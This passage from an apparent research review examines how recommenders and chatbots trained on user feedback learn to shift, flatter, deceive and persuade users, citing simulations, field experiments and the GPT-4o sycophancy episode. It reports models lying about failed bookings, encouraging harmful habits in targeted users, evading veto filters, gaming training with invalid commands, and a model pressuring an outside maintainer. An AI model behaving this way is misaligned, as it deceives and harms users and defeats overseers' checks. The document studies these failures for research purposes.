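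Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the agent by *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They chose a simple version that provably approaches the best policy, so that poor learning could not explain a harmless result. Then they ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the rule does not affect, it recommended what the user already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training.

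The first two phases could look much the same to the user, since both can include articles that don't interest them, but the agent shows those articles for different purposes. In the first phase it is exploring, while in the second it keeps showing unpopular articles after it has largely inferred the user's politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. It earned similar rewards, and they conclude that the agent tampers even when safer policies do about as well. I put less weight on this comparison than they do, because the cruder recommender polarises people too.

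The ten random articles include about three from the opposing side. Each multiplies the probability by 1.2, so three raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.69. In this simulated world, ordinary random exploration polarises people, and the learning agent does so on a larger scale to the users it works on.

The simulation shows that an agent will find and use a lever of this sort if one exists. It cannot show that real people have one, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves. They also list simpler limitations: there are only three sources, the sessions are short, users' interests never change for outside reasons, and large platforms use deep neural networks rather than simple Q-learning. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026), language models play the users, and each keeps a memory of what it has seen and periodically revises its tastes.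 No one has to write a polarisation rule, but the results depend on how faithfully the models imitate people changing their minds.

### How a change of training exposes the incentive

One precaution is to set the agent's discount factor γ to 0, so that it gains nothing from changing a user to earn more reward later. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

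In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns half a point more per round than always defecting, but a short-sighted agent, which maximises only its immediate reward, should defect. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to change the environment in a way that brings more reward later, such as by polarising a reader. With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected, as intended.

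Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique for tuning a learning system. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same and every agent was still short-sighted, but large populations often learned to cooperate. An agent that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is collecting the extra point. Its score is higher than a habitual defector's, so the procedure copies it, and cooperation can spread without any agent looking ahead.

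Even this extra layer was unnecessary. Krueger and colleagues ran a short-sighted Q-learning agent that took a random action 10% of the time, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating in about 80 to 90% of rounds. Such an agent mostly repeats its last action, so most of its data on cooperating come from rounds that follow cooperation, where rewards are higher. It can therefore attribute the benefit of its previous choice to its current one.

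The effect also appeared in a simulated news site, where showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation's rules guarantee some drift, so the relevant result is that population-based training increased it. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this increase appeared only in those that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, recommenders trained this way caused less drift than ordinary ones.

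As a countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which rotates the agents among copies of the environment so that another agent benefits from each investment. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most versions of the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

A company could reproduce the problem without population-based training. Suppose it runs twenty short-sighted recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and keeps those with the most clicks in the final week. It will tend to keep the ones whose users have become easiest to please. This is a version of the "human-driven RL" that Gilbert and colleagues describe, and it can happen without the engineers knowing that they are selecting for influence.

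### Long horizons in working systems

Some deployed recommenders now have long horizons by design. Li and colleagues built a system for Kwai's live streams that rewards a viewer's click, longer view, follow and paid gift as four steps in the relationship with a creator. The gift is the rarest, at about 0.01% of cases. From July to October 2024, the company assigned 20% of users, more than 20 million people, to the new system. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), while the number of weekly gift-givers rose by only 5.37%. If gifts make up most of the revenue, most of the increase came from higher spending per giver. Li and colleagues measure user satisfaction by session length, watch time and click rate, none of which would reveal that a viewer regretted a gift.

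*RecoMind* (2025) compares horizons more directly, using a live test of a policy that planned for the whole session against one that chose whatever looked best at the next step. The planning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. These figures don't show whether planning works by finding better sequences of videos or by making people less inclined to stop.

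Kuaishou's OneRec systems have a shorter horizon. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the first version matched the company's entire existing recommender in a test on 5% of traffic. OneRec was serving 25% of traffic by the time of the second version, which learns from how long each person plays a video compared with videos of similar length in their own history. The top quarter of plays count as successes, and an explicit "dislike" counts as a failure. The reward therefore covers one video at a time, although the developers name optimising long-term value directly as a next step.

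They also argue that rewards from real users avoid *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits errors in a model that stands in for users' judgement. Using real users does remove that model's errors, but the agent in the user-tampering simulation also learned from its users' own clicks, and it raised its reward by changing those users.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Field experiments can show whether feeds change people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of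 the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. These participants were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

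Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and participants who switched it on began to follow more of them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off again would not have restored the feed these participants started with. Among participants who recorded their feeds, the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

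The experiment switched the algorithm on for one group and off for another, who already used it when the study began, so it did not test whether switching it off undoes the effect of switching it on in the same people. Age, education and other recorded characteristics do not explain why the groups' results differed, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences, such as a desire for control, may contribute. The result also does not establish a social fatal state, which requires harm as well as persistence, and a shift in political opinion is not a harm merely because an algorithm helped to cause it.

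Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found little change in attitudes. Academics and researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with consenting users around the 2020 US election. The experiment most similar to the X study, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Judging by the figures in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. After three months, their political knowledge and polarisation had not changed significantly. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which more than halved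 the share of political news in people's feeds but also had little effect on polarisation.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for some of the 23,377 users in their sample, chosen at random. None of their eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, so a small sample cannot explain the difference between the two results.

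The findings are more consistent than they first appear. The Meta experiments removed an influence that people had lived with for years, and removing it on X also had no detectable effect on attitudes. Only the X study tested what happens when people who have been avoiding an algorithm start to use it. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect. They also say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, although they found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. The platforms also differ, since X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, which another company's might not.

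All these experiments compare one way of ranking posts with another. The X study shows that a ranking can shift opinions and have lasting effects on what people see, but the algorithm may not have learned to do this. It may promote activists because their posts attract clicks now, or because of choices its owner made. The null results at Meta do not rule out that a system with a longer horizon would learn to change people effectively, since nobody there trained a system to do this.

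To test for a learned strategy, researchers could randomly assign users to one of two recommenders that differ only in having a long or short horizon, then measure the users' opinions and interests outside the app. *RecoMind* made a similar comparison of horizons but reported only what people did on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people about their beliefs, but as outsiders they could only switch X's algorithm on or off.

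## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot writes its own content, so it can try many more ways of influencing someone than a recommender that picks from existing videos. Researchers have observed such influence develop by training a chatbot on simulated users' ratings and comparing its replies before and after training.

### The training loop

The language model behind a chatbot assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a warm reply in one conversation and a blunt one in another. This random variation is the exploration, and it happens without anyone setting aside a share of users for it, as in the 90/10 rule, or writing the variants in advance, as in an A/B test.

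Training on user feedback repeats four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with users, sampling a reply to each message.
2. The developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or other signals such as whether people continue the conversation.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that replies like the well-rated ones become more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The developer releases the adjusted model, and its conversations supply the next batch of ratings.

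At the third step, many developers add a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict ratings and can therefore score replies that no user has seen.

This loop can quickly make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that one reply in a hundred encourages a bad habit, users rate those replies highly, and each round of training doubles the odds of producing one. After seven rounds, 56% of replies would encourage a bad habit.

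### The case for asking users

The older method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on paid annotators' judgements of its replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the product's users. Users' ratings also cost the developer nothing and keep arriving as people find new uses for a chatbot. A user often knows things that an annotator can only guess, such as whether a suggested letter sounded right to the person sending it.

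Han and colleagues at Meta tested whether such signals are informative. They trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a reply. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received in live A/B tests. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were also 8% higher when the share of hearts in their first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher. The team treats this as evidence of satisfaction, although people who had become dependent on the assistant would come back too.

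Simulated users are another alternative to real ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant from the company Cursor that learns from its users' responses. They point out that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, so training on real people removes a source of error.

### Four simulated settings

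Simulation does have the advantage that nobody gets hurt. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop on simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a problem such as gambling or violence, wants to give in to it, and rates the chatbot highly for supporting that wish.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see and dislikes hearing about.
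- **Risky actions.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. If they do it, they have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Politics.** The user's question reveals an opinion, and the user rates agreement highly.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues used the average of the ratings it might give, weighted by their probabilities:

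r = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10).

A user model equally likely to give an 8 or a 9 therefore produces a reward of 8.5.

The training step used *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. This suits thumbs ratings, since users rarely see two replies to the same message. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. The updated model then held new conversations for the next round.

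Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling the pharmacy's medicines to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested watching the stock so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When users asked about risky actions, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. It also agreed with even the most extreme political views, an example of *sycophancy*, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

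The speed surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method explores only by random sampling and the best-rated replies often went against the model's safety training. Reward rose during training in all four settings. The researchers judged each chatbot when its reward was highest, since a developer would choose to release that version.

### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues call a user *gameable* if the chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. At first, all the simulated users were gameable. That may be realistic for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth. So in a second experiment on therapy talk, only some users were gameable. The chatbot received notes on each user, like those it might keep from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent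 and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else properly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why rarity gives so little protection. Say a candid reply earns 0.6 from everyone, and a reply that encourages the bad habit earns 0.9 from gameable users and 0.2 from the rest. If p is the probability that the user is gameable, encouragement pays when

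0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6,

which means when p is above 57%. With no information about the user, p is 2% and the candid reply wins easily. But a clue that raises p above 57% makes encouragement the better choice for that user, however few such users there are. The highest reward comes from a policy that looks for clues.

The chatbot can learn to identify gameable users from almost any clue. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it did with notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful, which would slow its exploration of harmful replies. In another version, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could identify gameable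 users only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safety data, filters and tests

One common precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data. Williams and colleagues did this with public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

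They also tried *veto* filters, in which another language model read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training, whatever their ratings. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter's instructions stated that the user could not see the booking tool and that hiding an error was deception. The filter removed the kind of deception that users were most likely to discover, because a traveller with a false confirmation will find out by the day of the flight, whereas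 someone who has decided to stay at home may never learn that the booking failed.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. One sycophancy test checked whether a user's hint altered the model's answer to a quiz question, and another checked whether the model praised a poem or an argument more when the user said they liked it. A third test measured offensive language. Scores often did not change even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users, and when only 2% of users were gameable, any difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without making therapy conversations much safer. The harmful behaviour depended on cues from training that the tests didn't contain, so an outside examiner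 without access to the training conversations would have had little chance of finding it.

Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasons before replying. Reading them helped less than one might hope, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The users in these experiments were language models following instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the instructions were unrealistic. For instance, the booking tools failed every time, which real ones don't. The largest model tested, Gemma-2 27B, showed the same pattern but is small by current standards. The main conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was too unstable to produce much more harm. These results don't establish how often a real chatbot would learn to manipulate people, but they show that training on users' ratings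 can find and reinforce manipulation even when only a few users reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals together, including whether replies are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and how up to date the model was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

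The update did well in automated tests and then in an A/B test on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people who tried this version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a channel to discuss it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had liked the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

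The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked in jest about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including replies that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

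The A/B test gave OpenAI's staff a chance to stop the update, but the ratings and return visits they checked favoured the flattering model. People who found the flattery ridiculous exposed the problem by complaining after the full release. A model that flattered only the users who welcomed it might have drawn far fewer complaints.

The rollback served as OpenAI's backup policy, but the version it restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GG did not include the reward added in the April update, so that reward probably does not fully explain the sycophancy. A rollback restores only the software, and some people had already had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.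 In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it felt colder. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testers, and to include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That will help only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than return visits, since HH did well on those.

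Companies still have commercial reasons to use such signals. In October 2025, an OpenAI memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That December, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

### Hearts, thumbs and code edits

Meta's experiment shows the effect of a rating signal more clearly, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight they gave it. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

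| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, an increase from 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. The other 998,720 prompts brought no heart, so the reward carries little information about most of the people whose chatbot it changed. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell, and the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom put a heart on them. It was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

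People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages in the data containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user said they were having a bad day, the original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply that left out the question and ended with a list of resources.

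*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers improved social chatbots over many releases, reports similar trouble with thumb ratings and with predictions of whether a user would continue. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these signals as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking sampled replies in training.

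Jackson and colleagues at Cursor work much faster and can release a new version of their coding assistant every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In A/B tests, the assistant's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But it also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The training program discarded examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so the assistant learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask too many questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's reward led to too few questions, so the side effects depend on the details of how each company turns behaviour into a score.

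Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because people trying to get work done notice when it goes wrong, and each attempt then becomes a bug report. This is a good argument for code, which either works or doesn't, and Cursor noticed the falling number of edits because it was monitoring them. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that gives someone a pleasing false belief, because the user has no reason to report a bug.

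### What people reward and what they can check

The evidence on whether people prefer flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of human judgements, including one from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two models. Whether people preferred the more validating reply depended on what the user had claimed and whether the claim was valid. Rewarding agreement with a valid claim is reasonable, but a model trained on many such cases may learn to agree in general.

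In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants liked a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot no more than the ordinary one, and possibly less. The ordinary models may already have been as agreeable as people wanted, and the paper notes that the result does not show that people dislike sycophancy in general. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that user ratings in their Claude study favoured potentially disempowering conversations, and they warn that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. The findings are compatible, since most people may dislike extra flattery while a minority rewards it. In the simulated therapy conversations, a minority was enough to create such incentives.

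A user can also reward a bad reply because they can't tell that it is wrong, even if they don't care for flattery. For a time, the best-known experiment on this was by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score the model receives in training. Their models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. Human judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

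After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely improved. On the story questions, with a reward model built for that task, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The models had learned to invent evidence and argue consistently for wrong answers.

The experiment has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language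 model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower correctness.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with human judges. Wen's team responded that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges cannot check everything either. The critique still removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It also weakens the case made by Williams and colleagues, who cited the Wen study as evidence that their simulated results would carry over to real people. Carroll co-wrote both the Williams paper and the critique. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

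The corrected experiment suggests that honesty can earn the higher reward when the rater has the information to check an answer. Withholding the story from the reward model was a flaw in the reading test, but many chatbot users also lack the information to check the answers they rate. Someone who asks whether a symptom is serious, for example, usually has to judge the answer by how it sounds.

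## Persuasion and negotiation learned by trial on people

A chatbot trained on ratings may learn, as a side effect, to influence its users. Researchers have also built chatbots to change people's minds, and have measured how much these chatbots gain from trying arguments on people.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

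To make the models more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The early conversations were exploration, and choosing the top-scoring draft exploited what was learned from them. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. The reward model helped commercial models less, possibly because their drafts are more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

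Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Choosing replies with the reward model cut the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer of two GPT-4o versions, which differed only in OpenAI's later training, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Of eight strategies tested in the models' instructions, the most effective was to give plenty of facts and evidence. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

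The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, people are persuaded by the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. The reward did not depend on accuracy.

The models made 466,769 checkable claims in these experiments, and about 19% were inaccurate, so participants read nearly 90,000 inaccurate claims, or about one per conversation. These participants had agreed to take part, unlike the Reddit users on whom University of Zurich researchers tested AI-written arguments. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model tried and failed to persuade an outside software maintainer, who had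 never agreed to take part, to approve its code.

### Against expert persuaders

A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, and AI moved them by 8.2 points more. AI's lead over 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, was 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. AI still led by 4.1 points when 43 of the debaters returned after practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place.

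The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

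Participants could barely tell whether a persuader's claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An agent that learns from these reactions gets almost no signal against saying false things.

Persuasion also changed what people did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by only 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions.

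### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The people in these experiments were paid to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic came up naturally. The rest had the ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

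Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, the hidden persuasion would be a shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the gap arose because the subject seldom came up: the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated group never encountered it. But this does not explain the whole gap, because the hidden instructions still raised a person's chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If each person reached this way had moved as far as others did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people reached moved by only 0.068.

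Passing mentions gave people little exposure to the subject, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also fade within days, since it was larger, at 0.099, among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, but these people were not a random group.

Users of even this restrained version were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to call their assistant biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it, with differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. The number of messages they sent did not fall detectably, so an operator who checked only usage would have missed this reaction. The researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week, which may have kept usage up.

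The assistant's instructions stayed the same for all eight weeks, so the experiment does not show how far an agent could get by trying different approaches and keeping those that worked. The researchers did some of this themselves after five weeks, when only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject. They added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share nearly doubled in three weeks. A company could make similar adjustments for longer and could also train the model.

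User ratings might restrain such a company a little. Velez and colleagues had a model answer the same opening messages under instructions to persuade openly, then used a reward model trained on preference data to score these replies and the ones in which the persuasion was hidden. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. Training on ratings would therefore discourage open persuasion more than hidden persuasion.

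### False beliefs and harmful choices

A shift in belief could be part of a social fatal state only if nothing the agent does can reverse it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a reversal in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it.

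The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The standard GPT-4o produced similar shifts in both directions. In both experiments, participants thought the chatbot that promoted the theory made stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the one that argued against it. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the misleading version.

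The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to nearly six points below where it had started. On average, then, the false belief was not a fatal state, because it could be reversed.

A real user would rarely get a correction like this one. It came immediately, and the researchers knew that the chatbot had lied and what it had lied about. A rebuttal also has fewer false claims to correct when a chatbot misleads with true statements. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for a theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the usual effect. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

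Developers' choices also matter. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 participants considered hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking with GPT-4o. The assistant was neutral with some participants and had a hidden goal of steering others to a particular harmful option.

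People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the purchasing decisions and 42% of the emotional ones when the assistant had the hidden goal, compared with 28% and 13% when it was neutral. The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28%. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference. At least three-quarters of the people it tried to mislead described it as helpful, and 8% to 29%, depending on the group, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

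### How long the effects last

Few of these studies followed people for long.

| Effect | Study | Last measured | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinion after one conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month later | 36–42% of the effect |
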